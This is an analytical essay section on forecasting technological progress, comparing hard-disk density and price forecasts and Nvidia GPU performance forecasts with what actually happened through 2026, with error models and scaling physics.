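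In the random walk model, a price shock is permanent, and the next forecast starts from the latest price. By contrast, a forecaster using a fitted line expects disk prices that end up above the line one year to return to it. Because shocks accumulate in the random walk, its forecasts get less reliable the further ahead they reach.

The forecast error has two sources. Over τ years ahead, the independent shocks add up to a variance of τσ². The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from *m* past yearly changes, which gives the estimate a variance of σ²/*m*. That mistake repeats every year, so after τ years it contributes τ²σ²/*m*. The total variance is approximately

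σ²(τ + τ²/m)

For a forecaster in 2006 who has 26 past yearly changes and wants to predict the price of disk storage in 2020, the term in brackets is 14 + 14²/26, or about 21.5. Multiplying by 0.32² gives a variance of 2.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.5 in logarithms, or a factor of 4.4 either way. In Kryder's comparison, the price of a megabyte fell about 63,000-fold over those 26 years. Fourteen more years at the same rate would bring a further fall of about 380-fold. Under the formula, there is roughly a two in three chance that the actual fall would be between 87-fold and 1,700-fold, and a 95 per cent chance that it would be between 20-fold and 7,500-fold.

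Nearly two thirds of that variance comes from future shocks, so even a forecaster who knew the true average rate would typically miss by a factor of more than three. The rest depends on the length of the record. With five past changes instead of 26, the bracketed term would rise from 21.5 to 53.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method with hindcasts, forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the result with what followed. They started with 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on five past cost changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast almost exactly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

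Farmer and Lafond traced the excess error to shocks that carry over from one year to the next, and matched the errors by letting 63 per cent of each year's shock also affect the following year. In the disk example, this raises the typical error from a factor of 4.4 to 7.4 and widens the 95 per cent range to between 7-fold and 21,000-fold. The 63 per cent figure is an average across technologies. The carry-over in the hard disk record is slightly negative, but Farmer and Lafond judged individual records too short to estimate it reliably.

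Even these ranges may be somewhat too optimistic. More than about 11 years ahead, technologies tended to improve more slowly than forecast, although there was much less data for forecasts that long. Farmer and Lafond also used the full records to drop the 13 technologies without clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to leave out.

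Forecasts improved with longer records, up to the 16 past changes that most of their tests allowed. This favours using a long-run average rather than the latest few years, but only if the average rate is stable. Farmer, who also worked on the study with Nagy, and Lafond accept that steady growth may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of 50 years or less.

Some forecasters extrapolate from total production instead of time. Under Wright's law, proposed in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that this method only slightly outperformed forecasts based on time, and the two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. If production grows by a steady percentage each year, both methods give the same forecast. Wright's law also requires a forecast of production.

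### Progress in steps

Technologies may not improve smoothly. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) proposed a model called Step And Wait, in which a technology's performance stays flat for a while, jumps, and stays flat again. Two linked formulas predict the size of the next jump and the time until it comes, using the technology's own history and the typical behaviour of the others in the sample.

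They tested the model on 25 technologies in six markets, including lamps, monitors, printers and computer storage. For each one, they held out the last five years of data and compared forecasts with what happened. The median error across technologies, measured in logarithms, was 0.20 for the step model and 0.45 for an exponential. Predicting no change gave 0.24, better than the exponential and every S-curve they tried. That is partly because some technologies in the sample went years without improving, but it is still a reason not to apply Moore's law to everything.

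The step model is harder to distinguish from smooth exponential growth for magnetic storage, because the jumps were small and frequent. The average jump was 0.35 in logarithms, or 42 per cent, and the average wait was only 1.25 years, the shortest of all 25 technologies, compared with nearly 20 years for incandescent lamps. The two models gave storage similar growth rates, 0.28 a year for the steps and 0.31 for the exponential. The step model's error on the hidden years was slightly lower, at 0.26 against 0.32, and two other models of irregular progress did slightly better still.

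Prices smooth the steps in density further. DSHR's Blog points out that a new generation of disks usually costs more per gigabyte than the previous one at first, then gets cheaper while both are on sale. In April 2013, one shop's cheapest 4-terabyte drive cost 6.7 cents a gigabyte, while its cheapest 3-terabyte drive cost 4.3 cents. A buyer looking for the cheapest storage sees a gradual decline in price, even when density has jumped.

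The model also misses the kind of change that mattered most for disks. It predicts jumps in performance, but the new read heads of the 1990s raised the growth rate of density, and the rate stayed high for years. The average size of past jumps would have given a forecaster little help in predicting when the growth rate would change.

Sood and colleagues found signs of acceleration across technologies. Growth rates rose with calendar time (correlation above 0.6). Much of this may come from the mix of technologies in the sample, because the older ones include lamps and batteries and the newer ones include wireless data links. Newer technologies can improve faster than older ones without any single technology speeding up.

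### Choices that change the answer

All these methods start from figures that someone has chosen, and the choice of years alone can change a forecast more than the choice of method. The table projects disk density from its 2006 level of 133 gigabits per square inch to 2020, using growth rates from different periods in its history.

| Years used | Growth per year | Forecast for 2020, per square inch |
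|---|---|---|
| 1971 to 1991 | 25% | 3 terabits |
| 2003 to 2006 | 40% | 15 terabits |
| 1971 to 2006 | 41% | 16 terabits |
| 1980 to 2006, starting from the ST506 | 54% | 54 terabits |
| 1991 to 1997 | 60% | 96 terabits |
| 1997 to 2003 | 100% | 2,200 terabits |

The highest forecast is about 700 times the lowest. Someone could show acceleration by using data from 1971 to 2003, or a slowdown by using data from 1997 to 2006. Nagy and colleagues quote Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They tried to avoid this by fitting the breakpoint in their two-piece curve to the data, but they still had to decide to use two pieces.

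The same effect appears in METR's data. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), task lengths doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023. Over five years, the first rate would multiply them by about 640 and the second by nearly 16,000.

Forecasts also depend on the measure chosen, even when two forecasters seem to be measuring the same thing. Farmer and Lafond's disk prices imply that storage per dollar grew by 79 per cent a year, while Kryder's comparison of two drives implies 53 per cent, counting from 1980. Over 14 years, those rates give gains of about 3,400-fold and 380-fold. Sood and colleagues, whose magnetic storage series goes back to 1937, found that density took 28 months to double, compared with about 18 months for the capacity of personal computer drives after 1980.

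Using only records, as Nagy and colleagues did, avoids the need to track every product and keeps weak machines from distorting the trend. The ST506, for example, would not appear in such a series because larger drives had already beaten it on density. But a series of records can never fall, and if progress stalls, the chart does not change until the next record arrives.

Record performance also depends on how many machines people looked at. The literature covers few early calculators but hundreds of computers from later decades, and the best of hundreds will usually be further above the average than the best of three. Better record-keeping could therefore explain some of the apparent acceleration in a long series.

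Long series must combine different technologies, since no single device lasted from the punch card to the optical disk, and this adds a further risk. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, argue that information technologies improve faster than energy technologies because engineers can work on their parts separately. If so, a series would bend upward where it switches from machines with closely interdependent parts to machines with separable ones. The bend would reflect a real but one-time gain, so a forecaster who fitted a smooth curve through it would be predicting another change of technology without knowing what it might be.

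## What happened to storage after 2006?

In November 2006, Kryder forecast that disks would store 14 terabits per square inch in 2020. Drives on sale around 2021 stored about 1.1 terabits per square inch, roughly a thirteenth of that. Density kept rising after 2006, but the recording method that was new that year reached its physical limit about when expected, and its replacement arrived ten years late.

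### Kryder's forecasts

In his slides, Kryder forecast that a consumer drive with four platters would grow from 750 gigabytes in 2006 to 3 terabytes (3,000 gigabytes) in 2010 and 12 terabytes in 2014. Its density would rise from 133 gigabits per square inch to 500 and then 2,000. His last forecast was for a 2020 server drive with a density of 14,000 gigabits per square inch and a price of $300.

The projected 2020 density is the 2006 density growing at 40 per cent a year, the rate at the time, which gives 14.8 terabits after fourteen years. This was cautious by the standards of 2006. The version of Kryder's law in *Scientific American*, a thousandfold gain in 15 years, would have given about 80 terabits.

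| | Kryder's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Density, 2014 | 2 terabits | 1 terabit |
| Largest consumer drive, 2014 | 12 TB | 6 TB in April, 8 TB in August |
| Density, 2020 | 14 terabits | about 1.1 terabits |
| Server drive, 2020 | 10 or 20 TB | 20 TB in 2021 |

The 2014 density comes from the Computer History Museum, which attributes it to a 6-terabyte Seagate drive with overlapping tracks, a technique called shingled recording. The later density and the 20-terabyte drive come from Tom's Hardware. Kryder's forecast for 2014 was too high by a factor of two, which is respectable for a forecast made eight years earlier. Most of the error came after 2014, when density grew by a tenth in about seven years.

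Kryder's forecast for server capacity looks right only by accident. It was for a fast drive with 2.5-inch platters, whereas the 20-terabyte drive of 2021 was a slower 3.5-inch model with about nine platters. If density had reached 14 terabits per square inch, the 3.5-inch consumer drive of 2020 would have held about 79 terabytes on four platters.

In 2009 Kryder raised the forecast, writing that a 2.5-inch drive with two platters would store more than 40 terabytes by 2020, according to The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014). The Register calculated that density would have to rise 44-fold in the remaining six years, or 88 per cent a year, and concluded that this would not happen.

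### Why small bits forget

The recording layer of a disk consists of tiny magnetic grains with irregular edges. Each bit covers many grains, and the read head senses their combined magnetism. The more grains a bit covers, the less their irregular edges matter and the clearer the signal. To make bits smaller without making the signal noisier, engineers therefore have to shrink the grains so that each bit still covers the same number.

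A grain stays magnetised in one direction because turning it takes energy, and heat constantly supplies small random amounts of energy. Kryder's slides give the formula for the average time τ before heat flips a grain, which rearranges to

τ = (1/f₀) × e^(KV/k_BT)

Here *V* is the grain's volume, *K* measures how strongly the material resists a change of magnetic direction, *T* is the temperature, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. f₀ is the number of chances per second that heat has to flip the grain, and physicists often take it to be about a billion.

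Because the grain's volume is in the exponent, a small change in size greatly changes how long the grain keeps its direction. If KV is 60 times k_BT, that time averages 3.6 billion years. Halving the volume, with nothing else changed, lowers the ratio to 30 and the average time to three hours. The superparamagnetic limit is the density at which grains are so small that stored data is lost this way.

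The way around it is a magnetically harder material, with a larger *K*. Kryder estimated that an iron-platinum alloy could support ten times the density of the cobalt alloys then in use. But grains that are harder for heat to flip are also harder for the head to write. The materials available for making heads limit the strength of the head's field, and by 2006 they left little room for improvement. Past a certain density, a designer therefore cannot make grains that are at once small, stable and writable by an ordinary head.

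The density limit depends on the design of the drive as well as on physics. Kryder's chart labels an earlier estimate, named after the researcher Stanley Charap, "broken". Engineers had passed it by changing the materials and geometry on which it was based. Someone in 2006 could reasonably have expected them to do so again.

### Perpendicular recording worked as planned

Perpendicular recording, which reached the market in 2005, magnetizes each bit into or out of the platter instead of flat along the track, as older drives did. A soft magnetic layer under the recording layer acts as a mirror image of the head's write pole, so the field passes straight down through the grains and is stronger there. The stronger field can write to a material whose magnetization is harder to reverse. The grains can also be tall and narrow, so they keep more of their volume while taking up less of the surface.

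The half of Kryder's forecast about perpendicular recording was very good. He expected the method to reach its thermal limit at about 1 terabit per square inch around 2012. Products reached that density in 2014 and 2015. By 2023, according to the Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives*, the method was near its limit at 1.2 terabits per square inch.

According to the same page, yearly density growth has been in single figures since about 2010, which can only be true as an average. If drives reached 500 gigabits in 2010, as Kryder forecast, density must have grown 19 per cent a year to reach 1 terabit in 2014, and then only about 2 per cent a year until 2023. The average over the 13 years is 7 per cent.

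### HAMR came ten years late

Heat-assisted magnetic recording, or HAMR, avoids the designer's dilemma by making the material briefly easy to write. A laser heats a tiny spot of the platter, the head writes while the spot is hot, and the spot cools and becomes hard to write again before the bit can flip. The spot reaches more than 400 °C, according to heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+*. The heating and cooling typically take less than a billionth of a second.

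Engineers at the American company RCA filed a patent on the principle behind HAMR in 1954, and Seagate began work on a modern version in the late 1990s. Kryder expected HAMR drives by 2014. The engineer David Rosenthal, who has followed these promises on his blog for years, lists several other promised dates in *Storage Roundup* (Rosenthal 2025).

| Date of forecast | When HAMR drives would arrive |
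|---|---|
| 2006 (Kryder) | 2014 |
| 2008 | from 2009 |
| 2012 | 2014 |
| 2018 | 2020 |
| What happened | general release in December 2024 |

Seagate did supply HAMR drives before then, but in small numbers, inside its own storage systems and to selected customers. Tom's Hardware's *Seagate's HAMR HDDs qualified by customers* reports that volume production started in 2024 instead of 2020. The 2018 roadmap also called for 48-terabyte drives in 2023 and possibly 100-terabyte drives by 2025 or 2026, but Seagate's largest drive in March 2026 held 44 terabytes.

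Seagate first demonstrated HAMR in 2002, so the delay had little to do with whether it worked. Ordinary optics cannot focus laser light to a spot as small as a bit, so engineers had to build a tiny metal structure into the head to concentrate the energy. The drives also needed glass platters, a new magnetic layer and new heads. All of these had to survive years of heating in a drive that customers expect almost never to fail, and Seagate had to make them cheaply enough to earn a profit. Rosenthal is not surprised that this took a couple of decades, but he criticizes the marketing and the journalists who took it at face value.

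Perpendicular recording had taken just as long. The Japanese engineer Shun-ichi Iwasaki showed its advantages in 1976, 29 years before the first product. A forecaster who knew that history might have expected HAMR to take a similar time from the late 1990s and arrive in the late 2020s.

Even if HAMR had arrived on time, it would not by itself have produced 14 terabits per square inch in 2020. Kryder estimated that it could reach 5 to 10 terabits, and he counted on combining it with bit-patterned media, which store each bit on a separate, pre-made magnetic island instead of a patch of random grains. According to his slides, the islands would need features 12.5 nanometres wide at 1 terabit per square inch, and the chip industry's roadmap did not include printing that fine within the next decade. At 14 terabits the features would be about 3.4 nanometres wide. He hoped that particles might arrange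 themselves into the pattern instead. The straight line on the chart therefore depended on two inventions, one of which had no known method of cheap manufacture.

### Twenty years of larger drives

While they waited for HAMR, manufacturers fitted more platters into the same case. Since 2013 they have filled high-capacity drives with helium, which is less dense than air and causes less turbulence, so the platters can be thinner. The largest drives went from 10 terabytes in 2016 to 20 in 2021, while storage density barely increased and manufacturers stopped advertising it. Going from seven platters to nine accounts for a factor of 1.3 in that doubling, and slightly larger platters and small gains in storage density account for the rest.

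On 3 March 2026 Seagate (2026) announced that ten-platter drives of up to 44 terabytes were in production with two large cloud companies. That is 59 times the capacity of the 750-gigabyte drive of 2006, or growth of about 23 per cent a year. If capacity had kept growing at the 55 per cent a year of 1979 to 2006, the drive of 2026 would have held about 5,000 terabytes. Dating the first Seagate drive to 1980 instead of 1979 makes the earlier growth rate higher and raises the figure to about 7,000. Even Kryder's 40 per cent a year would have given about 630.

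Part of the 59-fold gain comes from having ten platters instead of four. Capacity per platter grew 23-fold, from 187 gigabytes to 4.4 terabytes, or 17 per cent a year, but the growth was far from steady. Trantham (2024), in slides for Seagate, says capacity per platter took nine years to double under perpendicular recording, which puts it at about 1.2 terabytes in 2014.

| Period | Capacity per platter | Growth per year | Doubling time |
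|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2014 | 0.19 to 1.2 TB | 26% | 3.0 years |
| 2014 to 2023 | 1.2 to 2.4 TB | 8% | 9 years |
| 2023 to 2026 | 2.4 to 4.4 TB | 22% | 3.4 years |

Growth has therefore accelerated in the strict sense since HAMR arrived. The 44-terabyte drive slightly inflates the latest rate. With conventional recording, the same generation of drives holds at least 4 terabytes per platter, which puts growth at about 19 per cent a year. Either way, the pattern resembles the early 1990s, when a new read head ended two decades of slow growth, but the new rate is about half of the 40 per cent that counted as a slowdown in 2006.

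Seagate expects the recovery to last. Trantham forecast 5 terabytes per platter in 2027, and *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* (Shilov, 2026) reports that customers will begin testing 50-terabyte drives that year. According to the Russian news report *Seagate расписала производство жёстких дисков на 2028 год* (2026), the test drives are due by the end of 2027, so large shipments are more likely in 2028. In the laboratory, Seagate has reached 8 terabytes per platter, up from the 6.5 that *AI Driven Mass Storage Evolution* (El Batal and Prohofsky, 2025) reported a year earlier.

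Blocks & Files' *Seagate HAMRs out production deal for 44TB Mozaic4+ drives with hyperscaler* describes Seagate's plan for 10 terabytes per platter and 100-terabyte drives. Starting from 44 terabytes, drive capacity would pass 100 terabytes in the second half of 2028 if it grew 40 per cent a year, or in late 2030 if it grew 20 per cent. Seagate's history of delays is a reason to lean towards the later date, but this plan is easier to believe than its earlier ones because a generation of HAMR drives is already on sale.

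Speed lagged behind capacity, as it had before 2006. Kryder expected the consumer drive to read 500 megabytes a second by 2014. Seagate rated its 16-terabyte HAMR drives of 2019 at a little over 250. At that speed, reading one from end to end would take nearly 18 hours. Reading the 750-gigabyte drive at its rated 116 megabytes a second would take less than two hours.

### Prices fell more slowly after 2010

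In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed 40 per cent of the world's capacity for making disk drives, and the price of a gigabyte almost doubled. But the fall in prices had already slowed in 2010, as Rosenthal (2014) showed in *Talk at Seagate*, using price data collected by Preeti Gupta of the University of California, Santa Cruz. He attributed the slowdown to mergers among drive makers and the difficulty of moving to heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR).

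Rosenthal also had a more general explanation, which treats the smooth curve of Kryder's law as a series of S-curves, one for each recording technology. Engineers make the easy changes first, so each new technology costs more to develop than the last. A company whose profit margins and sales are not growing must then sell each generation for longer to recover its investment, which slows progress. This explanation fits the years after 2010 well, but not the 1990s, when growth sped up as each new type of recording head arrived.

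Gupta, Wildani and colleagues (2014), in *An Economic Perspective of Disk vs. Flash Media in Archival Storage*, calculated that disk storage cost more than seven times what it would have cost if the old trend had continued from 2010. They warned that the gap would grow to 200 times by 2020 if industry projections held.

Those multiples depend heavily on the old trend. Rosenthal's version of the projection has prices falling by 10 or 20 per cent a year and a gap of 130 to 300 times in 2020. For a gap of seven times in 2014 to grow that much in six years, the old trend must have had prices halving every year. That is faster than the 30 to 40 per cent a year that Rosenthal gave as the normal rate, or the 44 per cent average that Farmer and Lafond measured over two decades. If the old trend is set at 44 per cent, the gap is about four times in 2014 and a projected 35 to 70 times in 2020. All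 of these figures show a real slowdown, but the figure of 200 is misleading without its baseline.

The projection of future prices was more accurate. Rosenthal (2017), in *Patting Myself On The Back*, checked it against purchases by Backblaze, an online backup company. Backblaze paid around 5 cents a gigabyte in 2013 and about half that in 2017. This fall of 16 per cent a year was between the two rates he had used in the projection.

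Rosenthal cared about this because he worked on preserving academic journals for libraries, and a library has to keep replacing its disks. If it buys new ones every four years and the price falls by a fraction *r* each year, the price of storing the same data for ever, ignoring interest and running costs, is the first purchase multiplied by 1/(1 − (1 − *r*)⁴). If prices fall 40 per cent a year, the multiplier is 1.15, so a library that can afford the first set of disks can nearly afford them all. At 20 per cent it is 1.7, and at 10 per cent it is 2.9. *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2012) had already examined what would happen to archives if Kryder's law slowed or stopped, when most people in the field treated long-term storage as practically free.

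### The price rise of 2025 and 2026

Storage prices then rose because companies building data centres for artificial intelligence bought so many disks and flash drives, which store data on chips, that little was left for other buyers.

| Drive | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 TB disk, retail | $120 | $240 | 2× |
| 8 TB disk, retail | $200 | $400 | 2× |
| 30 TB disk, business | $495 | $1,216 | 2.5× |
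| 30 TB flash, business | $3,460 | $22,600 | 6.5× |

The retail prices, for September of each year, are from Engadget's *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*. The business prices, for the third quarter of 2025 and August 2026, are from Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*, which took them from an index by the storage company VDURA. VDURA sells systems that mix disks with flash, so it gains when flash looks expensive. It has also revised one of its past figures from $10,950 to $17,500. Buyers without a long-term contract may pay more than the index price for disks.

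Other sources also show prices rising. The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, checked 18 popular memory and storage products on Amazon's American site and found that all had risen in price, by 85 to 553 per cent, according to UA.News' *Amazon US memory and storage prices rise by 85–553%* (2026). In November SlashGear's *When Could SSD And HDD Prices Finally Come Down?* (2026) put the rise in disk prices at roughly 100 per cent. The storage company NetApp raised the price of its disk-based systems by 10 per cent from 31 October, and by up to 40 per cent for those with 24-terabyte drives, according to ServerNews' *Пора экономить*.

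Loynds also cites helium as a cause. Qatar supplies about a third of the world's helium, and Iranian missiles struck its main gas complex in March 2026. A shortage would raise the cost of the largest drives, but it cannot explain much of the general rise in prices, because small disks, most of which contain air, also doubled in price.

The retail price of disks per gigabyte is back where it was more than a decade ago. In April 2013 one shop's cheapest 4-terabyte drive cost about $268, and in September 2026 the average 4-terabyte drive cost $240, before adjusting for inflation. Capacity per platter more than tripled between those dates, so the change in price greatly understates the technical progress.

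Seagate's cost per terabyte was still falling while customers paid much more. 鲍 (2026) reports in *希捷电话会* that an analyst on the company's 27 October results call asked why that cost was now falling by a mid-single-digit percentage a year instead of the earlier 15 per cent. The finance chief answered that more expensive parts from outside suppliers had offset savings on the components Seagate makes itself. Most of the extra money from customers went into profit, and the company's gross margin passed 57 per cent.

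But the price rise also reflects the slow growth of density. Seagate said it would hold investment to between 4 and 6 per cent of revenue and would not increase the number of drives it builds. It expects better density to raise the total capacity it ships to data centres by about 25 per cent a year. When demand grows faster than that, the price rises until some customers decide not to buy. If density were growing at 40 per cent a year, the same number of drives would provide 5.4 times as much storage after five years, instead of three times as much.

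Cloud companies still have reasons to buy the newest drives at these prices. By El Batal and Prohofsky's figures, storing an exabyte (a million terabytes) takes 25,000 drives of 40 terabytes or 42,000 of 24 terabytes, and the larger drives use about 2 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year instead of 3.3 million. Disk also remains far cheaper than flash, whose price per terabyte rose from 7 times that of disk to nearly 19 times in the year to August.

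SlashGear expects flash prices to start falling in late 2027. Disk prices may take longer, because Seagate has allocated most of its data-centre output through 2028, and some of its contracts run to 2030.

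## What happened to graphics after 2006?

Graphics chips kept improving after 2006, but only about as fast as ordinary processors had improved before then. Nvidia's fastest gaming card went from 346 gigaflops in November 2006 to 104.8 teraflops in January 2025, a 303-fold gain, or 37 per cent a year. Nvidia had measured growth of 130 per cent a year up to 2007, and it published forecasts that turned out to be several times too high.

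### Nvidia checks its own trend

In 2008 Tamasi, the Nvidia executive who had calculated the growth rates for 1998 to 2007, tried them out on a card from 2003. He projected its figures forward five years and compared the results with the company's new GTX 200. The table gives his numbers in billions per second. One column is added, showing what five years at his printed rates would actually give. (Antialiasing smooths jagged edges by taking several samples in each pixel.)

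| Measure | 2003 card | Growth per year | His projection for 2008 | Printed rate for five years | GTX 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture lookups | 4 | 1.9× | 71 | 99 | 48 |
| Antialiasing samples | 2 | 2.2× | 252 | 103 | 153 |
| Depth tests | 4 | 1.9× | 52 | 99 | 38 |
| Floating-point operations | 12 | 2.3× | 752 | 772 | 1,080 |
| Bytes fetched from memory | 16 | 1.6× | 133 | 168 | 141 |

Arithmetic speed exceeded his projection by 44 per cent and memory bandwidth came within 6 per cent of it, but the three drawing speeds fell 27 to 39 per cent short. Even the arithmetic result depends on how Nvidia counted operations. The GTX 200 had 240 small processors running at 1.5 gigahertz, and Nvidia's figure of 1,080 gigaflops is based on each doing three operations per clock cycle. Counting only the main multiplication and addition gives 720 gigaflops, slightly below the projection.

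The test was also easier than it looks because the growth rates came from data up to 2007, which already included four of the five years being predicted. A proper hindcast would have used only data up to 2003.

### The forecasts for 2013 and 2015

Tamasi then forecast a 2013 chip with more than 20 teraflops, more than a terabyte per second of memory bandwidth and more than a trillion texture lookups per second. His growth rate of 2.3 times a year would have given 70 teraflops, so his forecast already implied slower growth of about 1.8 times a year.

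The fastest single-chip GeForce of 2013 was the GTX 780 Ti, released that November. According to Nvidia's specification page, it had 2,880 processors with a base clock of 875 megahertz and a boost clock of 928. At two operations per processor per clock cycle, that makes 5.0 to 5.3 teraflops.

In 2011 Tamasi made another forecast, for 2015. eTeknix's *nVidia Looking to the Future* reports his chart, which shows arithmetic speed rising from 228 gigaflops in 2007 to 2,703 in 2011, with a forecast of 32,040 in 2015. The article gives the growth rate as 2.35 times a year, but the 2007 and 2011 figures imply only 1.86 times a year. The printed rates for all five measures on the chart fit a gap of a little under three years between cards, so Nvidia was probably comparing cards released closer together than the chart's dates suggest.

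If so, the forecast was really for 2014. Gamers Nexus' *NVIDIA Predicts 1000% Gain in GPU Power by 2015 (ECGC Keynote)* (2011) describes the slide as showing targets for "2014/2015" and reports that Tamasi stressed these were projections, not product announcements. The starting point of 2,703 gigaflops was also high. In slides from the same year, NVIDIA (2011) rated its Tesla C2050 computing card at 1,030 gigaflops, so the higher figure probably didn't describe a single Nvidia chip.

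The GeForce Titan X of March 2015 is the card to compare with the forecast. The Register's *Nvidia tears wraps off GeForce Titan X (again) and $10,000 GPU brain* (2015) repeats Nvidia's figure of 7 teraflops, but the 3,072 processors and clock speeds listed in Tom's Hardware's *GeForce GTX Titan X Lands, Nvidia Finally Reveals Full Details* give 6.1 to 6.6 teraflops.

| Forecast | Measure | Forecast value | Fastest GeForce | Forecast too high by |
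|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2008 for 2013 | Teraflops | 20 or more | 5.3 | 3.7× |
| | Memory bandwidth | 1,000 GB/s or more | 336 GB/s | 3.0× |
| | Texture lookups | 1,000 billion/s or more | 210 billion/s | 4.8× |
| Made in 2011 for 2015 | Teraflops | 32 | 6.6 | 4.9× |
| | Memory bandwidth | 584 GB/s | 336 GB/s | 1.7× |
| | Texture lookups | 580 billion/s | 206 billion/s | 2.8× |

GeForce cards passed both arithmetic forecasts in 2020, seven years late for one and five years late for the other. Memory bandwidth did not rise between 2013 and 2015, and the texture rate fell slightly.

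Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang (2009), had made a more cautious forecast in a conference talk, but headlines exaggerated it. bit-tech's *Nvidia predicts 570x GPU performance boost* (2009) reported that graphics chips would become 570 times faster in six years. Huang's slide reads "50 * 1.5^6", and only the 1.5^6, a factor of 11.4, is growth in graphics chips.

The 50 is how many times faster a computer with a graphics chip already was than one without, under generous assumptions. If 99 per cent of a task can run in parallel and the graphics chip does that part 100 times faster, the whole task runs 1/(0.01 + 0.99/100), or about 50, times faster. Multiplying this by 11.4 to get 570 assumes that the remaining 1 per cent also speeds up 11.4-fold. Huang expected ordinary processors, which run that 1 per cent, to get only three times faster. With that figure, the same formula gives about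 240.

Growth of 1.5 times a year from the GTX 200 would have given about 12 teraflops in 2015, the closest of the three forecasts but still nearly twice the actual figure. By 2016 Huang had bet his engineer Brian Kelleher a dollar that one chip of the new generation could not reach 10 teraflops, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Drops Pascal Bomb With GP102 Based Titan X*. Kelleher won with an 11-teraflop chip.

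### From the GeForce 8800 to the RTX 5090

The figures for the three newest cards in the table come from Nvidia's white paper on the RTX 50 series. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 780 Ti* gives the power of the 2013 card, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce Titan X 12 GB Review* gives the power and chip size of the 2015 card. All the speeds count two operations per tick at the higher clock, so they are comparable across the period. The first row is the original GeForce 8800 GTX. Its memory was slower than that of the 2007 version Lindholm and Oberman described, which ran at 104 gigabytes a second.

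| Card | Released | Teraflops | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Power (watts) | Chip area (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce 8800 GTX | November 2006 | 0.35 | 86 | 150 | 470 |
| GTX 780 Ti | November 2013 | 5.3 | 336 | 250 | – |
| Titan X | March 2015 | 6.6 | 336 | 250 | 601 |
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 35.6 | 936 | 350 | 628 |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 82.6 | 1,008 | 450 | 609 |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 104.8 | 1,792 | 575 | 750 |

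Arithmetic speed grew by about 42 per cent a year from 2006 to 2015, 40 per cent from 2015 to 2022 and 11 per cent from 2022 to 2025. So growth was exponential for about sixteen years, at a much lower rate than before 2006, and then slowed again. If speed had kept growing by a factor of 2.3 a year after 2006, the RTX 5090 would have reached 1.3 million teraflops, about 12,600 times its actual speed.

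The RTX 5090 was still the top GeForce in late 2026. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU prices skyrocket to $9,000* reports a rumour that its successor will arrive in 2027, a year sooner than earlier rumours suggested. Growth over the 20 years to the end of 2026 was 33 per cent a year.

Cheaper cards improved even less in the latest generation. The RTX 5080 has 16 per cent more arithmetic speed than the card it replaced, the RTX 5070 Ti has 9 per cent more and the RTX 5070 has 6 per cent more. Even the top card, the RTX 5090, is slower than the RTX 4090 on one traditional measure. It can fill 424 billion pixels a second, compared with 444 billion for the RTX 4090.

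The number of processors on the top GeForce chip rose from 128 in 2007 to 21,760 in 2025, according to the industry analyst Peddie (2025) in *The Evolution of Shaders*. This 170-fold gain in 18 years is slower than Moore's law, since doubling every two years would have given a 512-fold gain. Peddie, however, calls it much faster than Moore's law and sees the period as proof that the law is alive. He got a growth rate of 994 per cent a year by dividing the total percentage increase by 17, which ignores compounding. The correct rate is about 33 per cent. The number of transistors rose more slowly still, from 681 million to 92 billion, doubling roughly every two and a half years even though the chip got bigger.

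### Why each new generation gained less

Robert Dennard and colleagues described in 1974 how transistors should behave as they shrink. Each transistor's power consumption is proportional to *C* × *V*² × *f*, where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the number of switches per second. If engineers make every dimension 0.7 times as large and lower the voltage by the same factor, capacitance also falls to 0.7 times its previous value and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. The power per transistor is then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, of its previous level.

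Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, and each uses half as much power, so the chip uses the same power as before. Each transistor also switches 1.4 times as fast, so the chip does 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times as much calculation.

This stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor needs a certain voltage to switch on, and lowering that threshold lets more current leak through the transistor while it is off. By the mid-2000s leakage had become a large part of the power that chips used, so engineers kept the voltage almost constant.

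At constant voltage, the energy used by each switch falls by only 30% per generation. A chip with twice as many transistors running at the old speed therefore uses 1.4 times the power. If power is held constant, each generation can do only 1.4 times as much calculation as the last, compared with 2.8 times under Dennard's rule. Over nine generations, or about 18 years, these rates compound to a 20-fold gain and a 10,000-fold gain, respectively.

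The actual improvement in efficiency fell between those two figures. The GeForce 8800 did 2.3 gigaflops per watt and the RTX 5090 does 182, a 79-fold gain, or a doubling about every 2.9 years. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019), which used data on 1,929 GPUs and 2,102 CPUs, found that efficiency doubled every three to four years. Chips improved more than the simple constant-voltage calculation implied, partly because newer designs switch off idle parts and adjust voltage and speed from moment to moment.

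Sun and colleagues took a milder view of Dennard scaling, finding that power per square millimetre had stayed roughly constant until the newest chips of 2019, which used unusually high power for their size. But on Nvidia's top cards, power per square millimetre rose steadily, from 0.32 watts in 2006 to 0.42 in 2015 and 0.77 in 2025. The 2006 figure is for typical use and the later ones are maximums, which exaggerates the rise since 2006 but not the rise since 2015.

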